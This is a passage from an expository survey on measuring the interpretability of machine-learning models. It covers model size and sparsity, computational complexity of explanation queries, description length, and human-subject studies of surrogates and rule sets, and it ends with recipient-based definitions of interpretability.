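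This is an argument against judging a model by its type, and someone who judges by size could agree with it. But Lipton also notes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path a single case takes through it. If the tree with 40,000 branches is balanced and each question concerns one feature, the applicant has to answer only about 16 questions to see how it led to her refusal. The short path makes her own case easy to follow, but she can still have no idea how the tree treats other people, and for that purpose its total size matters.

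Lipton adds that, to perform as well as deep networks, linear models often need features that experts have constructed from the raw data, and these may be hard to interpret. Even a clear feature can have a misleading weight. For example, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

A surrogate can be smaller than the original and still be a black box. In distillation, engineers train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", usually to reduce computing costs. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) studied the language model GPT2, which has 124 million parameters, and its student DistilGPT2, which has 82 million. The student is a third smaller, but nobody can understand it by reading its parameters, so Haskins and Adams had to investigate it with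 the same tools they used on the teacher.

The researchers gave both models texts containing a sequence of numbers, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and looked for the parts that predicted the next number. The student relied more heavily on fewer parts, some of which did jobs that the teacher split among several. It also lacked a part that the teacher used to detect repeated items. An analyst would have fewer parts to study in the student, but each might be harder to describe, and her findings might not apply to the teacher. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes training students to copy some of the teacher's internal workings as well as its outputs. That could help findings about the student apply to the teacher, but it would not by itself make the student easier to understand.

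Small size helps interpretability more when it means fewer connections between parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They removed everything a model did not need for a particular task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a Python program. What remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as what remained of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Nine connections were enough for the quotation mark task.

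Gao and colleagues measured interpretability mainly by the number of connections, but they called this "only a proxy" and spent about a day studying each of three circuits by hand. One circuit tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. This is much better evidence that they understood the circuit than its small size is. They also found that widening a model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made its circuits smaller, so the model with more parameters was more interpretable by their measure.

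More sparsity is not always better. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) allowed fewer and fewer units to be active in small networks trained on images of simple shapes. With both a hard limit and a penalty, many units stopped responding to anything, and few specialised in one property of the image. Overall error stayed stable, so someone who looked only at error and sparsity would have thought the networks were improving.

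### The difficulty of answering questions

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring interpretability by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model, rather than by counting the model's parts. By this measure, one type of model is more interpretable than another for a given question if answering it is a fundamentally easier computational problem for the first type.

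Suppose every feature is a yes-or-no fact, and a refused applicant wants to know the smallest number of facts she would have to change to be approved. For a linear model, a program can calculate how much each change would raise her score and make the most helpful changes first. For a decision tree, it can work up from the leaves, recording at each node the fewest changes that lead to an approval. Both methods take time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so no program can solve it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

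This result agrees with the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. But whether a tree or a linear model is easier to interpret depends on the question. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees the applicant's refusal is quick for a linear model and NP-complete for a tree. Counting how many possible applicants the model would approve is quick for a tree and extremely hard for a linear model. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they acknowledge that most definitions refer to people.

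Their measure suits the applicant who has a program to search her tree of 40,000 branches, because that tree counts as easy under it. However, "quick" means quick relative to the size of the model. Converting a network into a tree with millions of nodes would not make her question easy, because the program would have to build and search the whole tree.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies the same approach to ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. Explaining an ensemble can be intractable even if each of its members is tiny. The difficulty depends on the type of the members as well as their number. A program can efficiently explain a combination of a few decision trees, but generally not a combination of a few linear models.

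### Description length and human concepts

Many researchers look for sparse or compressed versions of a network because these often turn out to be easier to interpret. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to derive why. They treat an explanation as a message that describes a network to a person, and they want the shortest message that stays within a chosen margin of error. Nobody can compute its length directly, because that depends on what the person already knows. Instead, they prove an upper bound:

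$$L(\text{explanation}) \le L^{\text{rep}} + L^{\text{int}}$$

$L^{\text{rep}}$ is the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and how they are connected. $L^{\text{int}}$ is the number needed to relate those parts to concepts the person has. A program can compute only $L^{\text{rep}}$.

Their example is a network that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection:

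| Version of the network | Parts and connections | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour share a step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Animal and colour are separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The shortest version also keeps the two jobs separate, as a person probably would. Gauderis and colleagues write that the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than the direction of the change. But those numbers can change the direction too. At 1 bit per weight, the totals would be 304, 368 and 344, and the single block would be the shortest.

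A shorter description can also have parts that are harder to understand. Compression therefore shortens the total only if it saves more bits in $L^{\text{rep}}$ than it adds to $L^{\text{int}}$. To guarantee this, Gauderis and colleagues assume a code that never gives a shorter description to a network whose parts are harder to relate to human concepts. Under that assumption, compressing a network can't make its parts harder to interpret, so the total must fall. The proof is valid, but the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Designing such a code would first require finding out which networks people find easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in the animal example does not have this property.

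They hope that a suitable code exists because of a conjecture they call "explanatory optimism", which holds, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its subject. They also rely on the idea that the functions networks learn can be broken into a manageable number of small parts. Their theorems do not depend on the conjecture, but without it there is little reason to expect compression to uncover concepts people recognise. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound, the bound can fall while the shortest possible explanation stays the same length.

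Gauderis and colleagues also concede that description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Like the unificationist account of explanation, this measure would count the tree with 40,000 branches as simple if a few lines of code could generate it.

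## What tests with people show about comprehension

People get tired, lose their place and make mistakes, and description length doesn't account for this. Some researchers have therefore tested how well people can use models of different sizes and forms.

### Comprehension as performance

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, define comprehensibility by counting mistakes. One model is more comprehensible than another for a given task if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, drawn at random from those the task involves. In symbols, if $u(x,m)$ is the answer a person reaches by working through model $m$ for case $x$, then $m_1$ is more comprehensible than $m_2$ when

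$$\Pr[\,u(x,m_1) \neq m_1(x)\,] < \Pr[\,u(x,m_2) \neq m_2(x)\,]$$

A mistake here means departing from the model's answer, not from the truth. A loan officer who follows a bad rule correctly makes none.

The definition does not refer to size. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeat a joke about driving directions that tell you to take every left turn unless it leads onto a highway with a prime number or a street named after a president. Most drivers would get lost following these directions, even though they are very short.

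Fürnkranz and colleagues also distinguish comprehensibility from *plausibility*, which is how likely a user is to accept a model. The rule "approve everybody" is easy to apply correctly, but few people would accept it as an explanation of how a lender decides.

With a surrogate, two things can go wrong. The person may misapply the surrogate, and the surrogate may disagree with the black box. Suppose there are two possible answers, the surrogate has fidelity $F$, and the person applies it correctly with probability $c$. If her slips have nothing to do with where the two models disagree, the chance that she correctly predicts the black box's answer is

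$$P = cF + (1-c)(1-F)$$

The second term covers cases where her mistake happens to cancel the surrogate's error. If the surrogate has a fidelity of 90% and she applies it correctly 95% of the time, she will predict the black box correctly 86% of the time.

Studies give people several kinds of task:

| Task | What a loan officer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict whether the model will approve an applicant |
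| What-if question | Say whether paying off 10,000 of debt would change the answer |
| Finding errors | Notice that the model is wrong about an unusual applicant |
| Assisted decision | Decide whether to lend, with the model's help |
| Rating | Say how clear or convincing the model seems |

Simulation and what-if questions fit Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition, because both require applying the model to a case. The other tasks also depend on what the officer knows about borrowers, how closely she pays attention and what she is willing to believe. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a what-if test for language models that explain their own answers. People read the explanation, then predict how the model will answer altered questions.

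### Rule counts and reading time

A 2016 experiment shows that counting rules can be misleading. The researchers gave each of 47 students in a Stanford data-mining course one of two models that diagnosed diseases. One was a decision set, in which each rule applies independently of the others. The other was a decision list, in which a rule applies only if none of the rules above it did. The students answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether a smoker with a respiratory illness was certain to have lung cancer, and described two diseases in their own words.

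Students with the decision set answered 97% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 82% for students with the decision list. The gap was much larger for the descriptions, of which 81% were correct with the set and 17% with the list. Correct descriptions took less than two minutes with the set and more than six with the list.

Yet the list had 11 rules and the set had 12. The list was probably shorter too, with about 16 conditions against 38 if its rules were of similar length. The list was harder to use because, to understand its last rule, a reader has to remember that the ten above it did not apply. The format may not explain the whole gap, since different algorithms produced the two models and the list left out two of the six diseases.

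In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues studied decision sets more closely by changing one kind of complexity at a time. They recruited 900 people online and asked them about the food preferences or medical treatment of invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One line in a set might state that an alien wants dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. People had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect it.

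The table gives the average extra time that people needed to reach a correct answer:

| Addition to the decision set | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

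Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one intermediate concept to five added about 24 seconds. The number of concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither.

None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy, so the experiment did not show that the longer decision sets were less comprehensible by Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the differences appeared in the times instead. The extra seconds would still matter to someone who reviews hundreds of loans a day.

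An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. A lender might define "stretched" as having debts above half of income and at least one missed payment, and then write rules about stretched applicants. In tests by Lage and colleagues, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules used such a name than when the rules spelled out the conditions every time. The researchers had expected names to help, which is also what programmers usually expect.

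The large effect of concepts may be partly due to the design of the experiments. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same experiments, explains that people had to work through every concept to reach the answer. They could skip most of an added line if it did not mention the alien's circumstances. So the number of steps a question requires seems to matter more than the amount of text, which fits Lipton's point that a short path through a large tree can be easy to follow.

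### Seeing a model's weights

Model size had a clearer effect on simulation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people and preregistered hypotheses. Participants used a linear model to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments. The model had either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so that the groups differed only in how the model looked.

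In the first two experiments, people studied ten examples and then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model made the largest errors, doing worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned to compare these last two groups, but the result was the same in both experiments. People can therefore find a model with eight visible weights harder to predict than a model they know only from examples of its behaviour.

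A newer experiment, which used actual surrogates, found no such effect. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to judge the quality of wines and whether mushrooms were edible. They gave 340 people a surrogate for one of the networks, which was a decision tree, a set of weights, or a mixture of the two. The trees had a depth of two or three, and the sets of weights used three or six features. The researchers chose the cases so that every surrogate agreed with its network on 90% of them.

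The surrogate's size made no significant difference to how well people predicted the networks' outputs. This is weak evidence that size is unimportant, because even the larger surrogates were small and each version had only about 28 users. The surrogate's form mattered more, and the better form depended on the data. People who could see the surrogate predicted the mushroom network's output correctly 78.7% of the time with rules and 65.6% with weights. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushroom data because its relationships were less linear.

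Since the surrogates matched the network's output 90% of the time, someone who applied them perfectly would have scored only 90%. By the formula above, people applied the mushroom rules correctly in about 86% of cases and the weights in about 70%. If Rawshan and colleagues had not held fidelity constant, nobody could have told whether a low score came from a confusing surrogate or an inaccurate one.

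People also had to predict some cases from memory. Among those who had learned the rules, accuracy fell from 78.7% with the rules in view to 63.9% without them for mushrooms, and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Those who had learned the weights did about as well with or without them, scoring 72.3% from memory for wine. A loan officer who can keep the surrogate on her screen may therefore need a different kind of surrogate than an officer who has to remember it.

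What-if questions were much harder. People had to change one feature of a wine so that the network would change its answer, and they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. The surrogates caused some of these failures. Rawshan and colleagues found signs that the surrogates' decision boundaries differed substantially from the networks', so a change large enough to alter the surrogate's answer could be too small to alter the network's. The 90% fidelity applied only to the original wines.

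### Finding errors and making decisions

People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily use the model well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also asked people for their own estimate of each price. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights. On average, both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prediction.

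The researchers then added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices, typical of the rest of the country.

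In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw its weights did not correct it less than the others did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had earlier distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and that estimating first had prevented this. In the fourth experiment, they warned some people that the layout was unusual. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when they had no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

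The researchers had found the troublesome apartment by looking at the model's weights. They could see from the large weight on bathrooms where the model would fail. Transparency therefore helped people who were looking for a fault and had time to think, but hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed each of 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and asked them to choose the model that would be more accurate in New York. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Each explanation was a bar chart of the most important features, with 1 to 19 bars.

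The number of bars in the charts had no detectable effect on whether people chose the better model. Dinu and colleagues therefore question whether the ability to simulate a model is a good stand-in for interpretability. The result may be due to how their task differs from simulation. A person may need to notice only one strange bar to see that a model has learned the wrong city's prices, and the charts showed the most important features first.

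They also included a placebo, a chart with random bars. People who saw it chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for charts made with SHAP and 50.9% for the weights of one kind of linear model. On one version of the data, the placebo group reached 60.2%. The random bars contained no information, but the screen also showed each model's error on the listing, and choosing the model with the smaller error would have given the right answer in six of the ten cases. Without the placebo, a researcher could have mistaken a score of 60% for evidence that an explanation worked.

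### When people prefer longer rules

Shorter explanations are not always more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed 258 people pairs of prediction rules, one longer than the other, and asked which was more plausible. For example, one rule classed a mushroom as edible because of its smell, and another because of its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The rules in a pair usually covered a similar number of cases and were right about equally often, but people did not see those figures. They made 1,002 judgments in total.

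The researchers measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's $\tau$, which is positive here if people tended to prefer the longer rule:

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

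Only the results for mushrooms and cities were statistically significant. The mushroom result is weaker than it looks because the analysis treated all 250 judgments as independent, although they concerned the same ten pairs. But there was no sign on any subject that people preferred shorter rules.

One possible reason is the *conjunction fallacy*. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most of them (85%) thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail makes the description fit Linda better but also makes it less probable. An extra condition might make a rule more convincing in the same way.

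People might also misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party doesn't mean only those who are both. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with new participants, who first had to answer questions that required the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities ($\tau = -0.03$) but remained for mushrooms ($\tau = 0.28$), so misreading can explain only part of the preference.

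In a further experiment, people saw how often each rule about films had been right. One rule might be right about 518 of 995 films (52%) and another about 29 of 55 (53%). People tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage, but the number of films the percentage was based on made no significant difference. Longer rules often have higher percentages based on fewer cases, so readers who ignore the number of cases will tend to find longer rules more convincing than they should.

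People's knowledge of the subject may also affect which models they find comprehensible. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 100 students found larger models more comprehensible for data about labour agreements, but smaller ones more comprehensible for data about contact lenses. The students probably knew something about labour agreements. In another study, doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short, and preferred explanations that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis from every feature. These studies recorded what people liked, so they are compatible with others in which people made more mistakes with larger models.

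### Persuasive and faithful explanations

The main objection to testing explanations on people is that people may favor the wrong ones. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes *descriptive* explanations, which are as faithful as their type of model allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the user. By this definition, even cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that people can read it makes it more persuasive.

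Herman worries that people trust and understand a model more easily if it matches what they already believe. Methods that produce such models will score well in user studies. Researchers will publish and build on those methods, and explanations may gradually become more flattering and less faithful without anybody intending it.

Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. *How do I fool you?* (2019) presents a way to do this and a study in which such explanations led experts in the relevant field to trust a problematic black box. An explanation with high fidelity can still mislead, as the surrogate that used postcodes instead of income did.

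The problem remains even if we define comprehension by performance. Suppose a lender's network refuses anyone with a missed payment and, for no obvious reason, anyone who has spent more than 15 years in the same job. Among 1,000 applicants, 40 have been in their jobs that long but have missed no payments. A plausible surrogate that uses only missed payments therefore has a fidelity of 96%, while a faithful one that uses both conditions has a fidelity of 100%.

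Loan officers slip on 2% of ordinary cases with either surrogate. But the condition about long service seems so odd that officers with the faithful surrogate overlook it half the time:

| Score | Plausible surrogate | Faithful surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the surrogate correctly | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| Predicting the network, all applicants | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| Predicting the network, the 40 long-serving applicants | 2% | 50% |

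The plausible surrogate is more comprehensible by Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition, but a lender who chose it for that reason would never learn about the network's strangest behavior. Comparing the officers' answers with the network's reverses the ranking, but only by two percentage points. The difference becomes obvious only if the test includes many cases in which the network does something people would not expect.

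### How a study can guard against persuasion

A study should therefore ask people to predict the black box's outputs, not just the surrogate's, and should report the surrogate's fidelity separately. It also needs a comparison group that sees no explanation or a random one. Otherwise, people who already know that lenders dislike missed payments will appear to have learned it from the surrogate.

Lage and colleagues used invented aliens, which is another way to remove the influence of prior beliefs. But people have no mistaken beliefs about an alien's diet for an explanation to confirm, so such a study can test whether they can follow an explanation, not whether they would accept one that contradicted their beliefs.

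Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied faithfulness directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using highlighted charts instead of surrogates. Each of their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated classifier had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. Other peaks and valleys occurred at random, so people needed the highlighting to know where to look. For some participants, the highlighting covered exactly the right stretch. For others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place.

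After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted the class of 20 more lines without feedback. They averaged 69% correct with perfect (100%) highlighting, 62.5% at the 85% level, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Scores clearly fell between the 100% and 70% levels, but the drop between 100% and 85% may have been due to chance. A prediction test of this size can therefore detect a seriously unfaithful explanation but can miss a slightly unfaithful one.

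People's ratings of the explanations were a poor substitute for the test, because they correlated with performance only in the group with perfect highlighting. Ratings would therefore have been least informative where the explanations were wrong. Lage and colleagues had found that difficulty ratings largely followed response times, but their participants worked from correct rules and were paid a fixed amount, which gave them a reason to dislike anything that took longer.

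Prediction is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Even with perfect highlighting, only 14 of 51 people named the right pattern when Baer and colleagues asked them what the classifier used, and some who predicted well described the wrong one. They may have learned to recognise the pattern without being able to describe it, or they may have found a different pattern that worked well enough on those lines. Asking for both a prediction and a description at least lets researchers see when the two disagree.

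Herman suggests two remedies of a different kind. One is to build the explanation in two stages, first making it as faithful as possible and then adapting it to the user, so that anyone can measure how much fidelity the second stage cost. The other is to write the user's beliefs into the formula for choosing an explanation, as a penalty for contradicting them:

$$C_{\text{user}} \sum_i \big(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\big)^2$$

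Here $y_{\text{user}}(x_i)$ is the answer the user expects for case $x_i$, $\hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)$ is the explanation's answer, and $C_{\text{user}}$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the user trusts her own judgment over the explanation. The formula makes the weight given to flattery explicit, so a regulator could ask about it. But Herman admits that collecting people's beliefs is expensive and that any belief left out of the formula could still bias the result. The two-stage method looks more practical because it requires only two fidelity scores.

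### People and models missing from the tests

Many experiments leave out the people who struggle most. Lage and colleagues analysed the answers of only 367 of their 900 recruits, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who did not pass a screening test and kept 340. These exclusions were reasonable, since people who click at random would hide any real effect. But a lender cannot limit its explanations to refused applicants who pass such a test, and some of them would presumably fail. On the other hand, doctors or loan officers with weeks of training might do better than anyone in these experiments.

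Averages also hide differences between cases. In Dinu and colleagues' experiment, which listing people saw affected their success more than nearly anything else the researchers measured, including the number of features in the chart. People who easily apply a surrogate to ten typical applicants could still fail to apply it to the eleventh.

The models were also small. Lage and colleagues' longest decision set had ten lines, and Rawshan and colleagues' deepest tree was three questions deep. Almost certainly nobody could hold 12,802 rules in mind, but we can't tell from these experiments at what size in between people begin to fail. Participants also had to work from what was on the screen or in their memory. None had a program that could search the model for them, so the results do not apply to the applicant who uses such a program to search her tree of 40,000 branches.

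## Explanations for a chosen recipient, human or machine

A search program can use a decision tree too complex for any loan officer to follow. Some researchers have therefore defined interpretability relative to the explanation's *recipient*, which may be a person or another model.

### Explanation as improvement

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, call the recipient the "target model" and judge an explanation by how much the recipient improves at a task. Let $M$ be the recipient beforehand, $M'$ the recipient afterwards, and $e$ the expected error. A procedure for passing on information is *δ-interpretable* if

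$$e(M') \le \delta \cdot e(M), \qquad M, M' \in \mathcal{H}$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is a class of models, such as linear models, and the recipient must belong to it both before and after receiving the explanation. This stops the explainer from swapping the recipient for a more powerful kind of model. It also limits what counts as useful information. For example, a linear model can give debt more weight, but it cannot use the information that debt matters more for people with missed payments, because it has no term that combines the two features.

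A δ of 0.5 means that the recipient's error has at least halved. If the error grows, δ is above 1, and Dhurandhar and colleagues describe such a teacher as "interpretable but bad". Almost any procedure has some δ, so the definition provides a scale, not a test that a procedure can fail. They place a range of methods on this scale, including these four:

| Case | Recipient | What counts as error | δ |
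|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | Linear model | Gap between predicted and actual costs | 0.925 |
| Tree extraction | Decision tree | Disagreement with a random forest | 0.4 |
| Chip-making | Engineer | Silicon wafers outside specification | 0.95 |
| Defensive distillation | Deep neural network | Misread handwritten digits | 1.27 |

In the medical case, a complex model predicted people's future health costs from 264 groups of diagnoses, and the recipient was a linear model that used 32 broader groups. The linear model's average error was 103.64% of the average cost. The team that built the models then added 19 of the 264 groups to the linear model, which lowered its error to 95.83%. Dividing the new error by the old one gives a δ of 0.925.

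The complex model's error was 96.52%, so the recipient, a linear model, ended up slightly more accurate. The team had chosen the 19 groups by testing their statistical significance and checking that they applied to many kinds of spending. The linear model may therefore have improved because it had better features, without anyone learning how the complex model worked. Dhurandhar and colleagues concede that adding 19 features also changes the class of models in the usual mathematical sense, but reply that experts can still understand the longer model. So they use human judgment to decide what counts as the same class, even though their definition doesn't mention people.

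In the tree extraction case, a random forest predicted type 2 diabetes from 382 features of 578 patients. An ordinary decision tree agreed with the forest on 85% of cases, and a tree extracted from the forest agreed on 94%. Disagreement fell from 15% to 6%, so δ is 0.06/0.15 = 0.4. Dhurandhar and colleagues list the recipient in this case as a human, but both agreement figures are for trees. For human experts, they report only similar "qualitative gains".

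We can't conclude from these figures that the forest was explained better than the model of medical costs, because "error" means disagreement with the black box in one case and disagreement with the truth in the other.

### When the most accurate model is not the best teacher

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested whether a better complex model makes a better teacher. They trained five networks, with about 25,000 to 1.2 million parameters, on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The recipient was a single-layer network with about 8,000 parameters.

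The five teachers were trained on half of the training images. Each teacher then computed its confidence in the correct digit for each image in the other half. The recipient was trained on this second half, with more weight on images for which the teacher's confidence was high. The weights gave the recipient information about which images were easy.

The largest network was the most accurate of the five, but it lowered the recipient's error by only about 2% (δ = 0.98). A network with about 50,000 parameters lowered it by about 5% (δ = 0.95), more than any other teacher. The largest network was almost completely confident about nearly 98% of the images, so its advice effectively treated them all alike. The smaller network was less confident, so it passed on more information about which images were difficult.

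The differences are small, and Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that another procedure might get more out of the largest network. But the result shows that δ measures the teacher, the procedure and the recipient together. A high δ may mean only that the procedure was a poor way to pass on the information.

The procedure had a larger effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. A complex network classified 84.5% of the photographs correctly, and a recipient one-fifth its size managed 73.2% by itself. With weighted examples, the recipient reached 76.3%. When it instead trained to imitate the complex network's outputs, the usual way to make a surrogate, it reached only 65.8%. The imitator can't have been a very faithful surrogate either, because the gap between its accuracy and the complex network's means the two disagreed on at least 18.7% of the photographs.

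### A recipient as complex as the black box

Dhurandhar and colleagues write that the recipient belongs to "a simpler complexity class" than the model it learns from, but one recipient in their table is a deep neural network no simpler than that model. It comes from work on defensive distillation, in which engineers train one network on the outputs of another of the same size so that the new network is harder to fool with tiny changes to an image.

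An earlier version of the framework suggests how this happened. In *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) allowed the recipient to be anything from a linear model to "an entity with superhuman capabilities". In that version, the recipient did not have to be interpretable, because it served only as a benchmark for whether the information was relevant. In 2018 they dropped the superhuman recipient and described recipients as simple models that people can usually interpret directly. But they kept the deep network in the table and did not add simplicity to the formal definition.

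That omission matters because a copy gets a perfect score under the formal definition. Suppose the lender has two neural networks of the same design and wants to explain network 1 to network 2. It can overwrite the weights of network 2 with those of network 1. Network 2 stays in its class, and its disagreement with network 1 falls to zero, so δ is 0. This wouldn't work with a linear recipient, because no choice of weights would let it reproduce a nonlinear network.

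Requiring a simple recipient therefore serves the same purpose here as requiring a comprehensible surrogate did in Guidotti and colleagues' definition. But it also excludes from the explanation anything about the black box that the recipient can't represent, such as an interaction between two features.

### What an improvement is evidence of

Dhurandhar and colleagues defend their focus on performance with the example of a parent who judges a teacher by testing the child before and after a lesson. An observer who cannot talk with the recipient can detect only a change in performance. Even someone who feels she understands an idea has to test herself to be sure.

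This is a good reason to treat improvement as evidence, but a recipient can improve for reasons unrelated to explanation. If the lender gave a loan officer a thousand more records of past borrowers, she would probably predict repayment better without learning anything about the network. Under the general definition, this would count as an explanation, because the definition does not require a complex model. The MNIST experiment did involve a complex model, but the recipient got only one number per image from it. Those numbers show which digits were hard for the teacher to classify, but they don't show how it recognised them.

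A recipient can also learn something about the black box without getting better at the task. Suppose the officer wrongly predicts whether 15 out of 100 borrowers will repay, and wrongly guesses the network's decision on 20 of them. A surrogate then shows her that the network refuses people who have spent more than 15 years in one job. She thinks this is a silly rule and ignores it in her own decisions. She now misjudges the network's decision on only 5 borrowers, but she is still wrong about repayment for 15:

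| Error measured against | Before | After | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the borrower repaid | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| The network's decision | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |

If the aim is to explain the network, the error should measure disagreement with the network on new cases. The δ in the tree extraction case meets this standard better than the δ in the medical costs case. Even then, a low δ shows only that the recipient can predict what the network will do. The surrogate that used postcodes instead of income would also have lowered the officer's δ.

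In the chip-making case, Dhurandhar and colleagues showed the engineer a list of at most four rules, learned from data on 8,926 wafers with thousands of measurements each. He worked out that some gas flows were faulty and fixed them, and the share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%. His δ of 0.95 looks worse than the 0.4 for tree extraction, but the rules helped him find and remove a real cause, which was more useful than a prediction.

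### Predicting a model's answers after translation

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, define the ability to predict a model more exactly. The recipient may describe the world in different terms from the model, so they include two translations. One, $\tau_X$, turns the model's inputs into terms the recipient uses. The other, $\tau_Y$, does the same for its outputs. If $b$ is the model and $m$ is a model that the recipient can hold in mind, they require that for every input $x$

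$$m(\tau_X(x)) = \tau_Y(b(x))$$

They call this *inference equivariance*. Suppose the lender's network receives "$x_4 = 2$" and returns 0. A loan officer can translate the input into "two missed payments" and predict "refuse", or she can run the network and translate its output, 0, into "refuse". The condition holds if both methods give the same answer for every input.

Whether it holds depends on the recipient. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can reason only with weighted sums, and a researcher who can also handle a sum whose slope changes at some point. The model leans towards "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. For any weighted sum $s$,

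$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)$$

The student needs both scores on the right to be above the cut-off and both scores on the left to be below it, which is impossible. The researcher can use $x_1 + x_2 - 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so she can predict the model and the student can't.

The condition requires only that a suitable $m$ exists among the models the recipient could hold in mind, so it can hold even if the researcher has never thought of the formula. A test on people is stricter because it checks whether they can actually predict the answers.

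Like alignment maps, the translations need limits, because an unrestricted $\tau_X$ could run the network itself and output the answer. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require translations to preserve concepts. "Black" can be translated into the French "noir" but not into "un", because "black" and "un" do not apply to the same objects.

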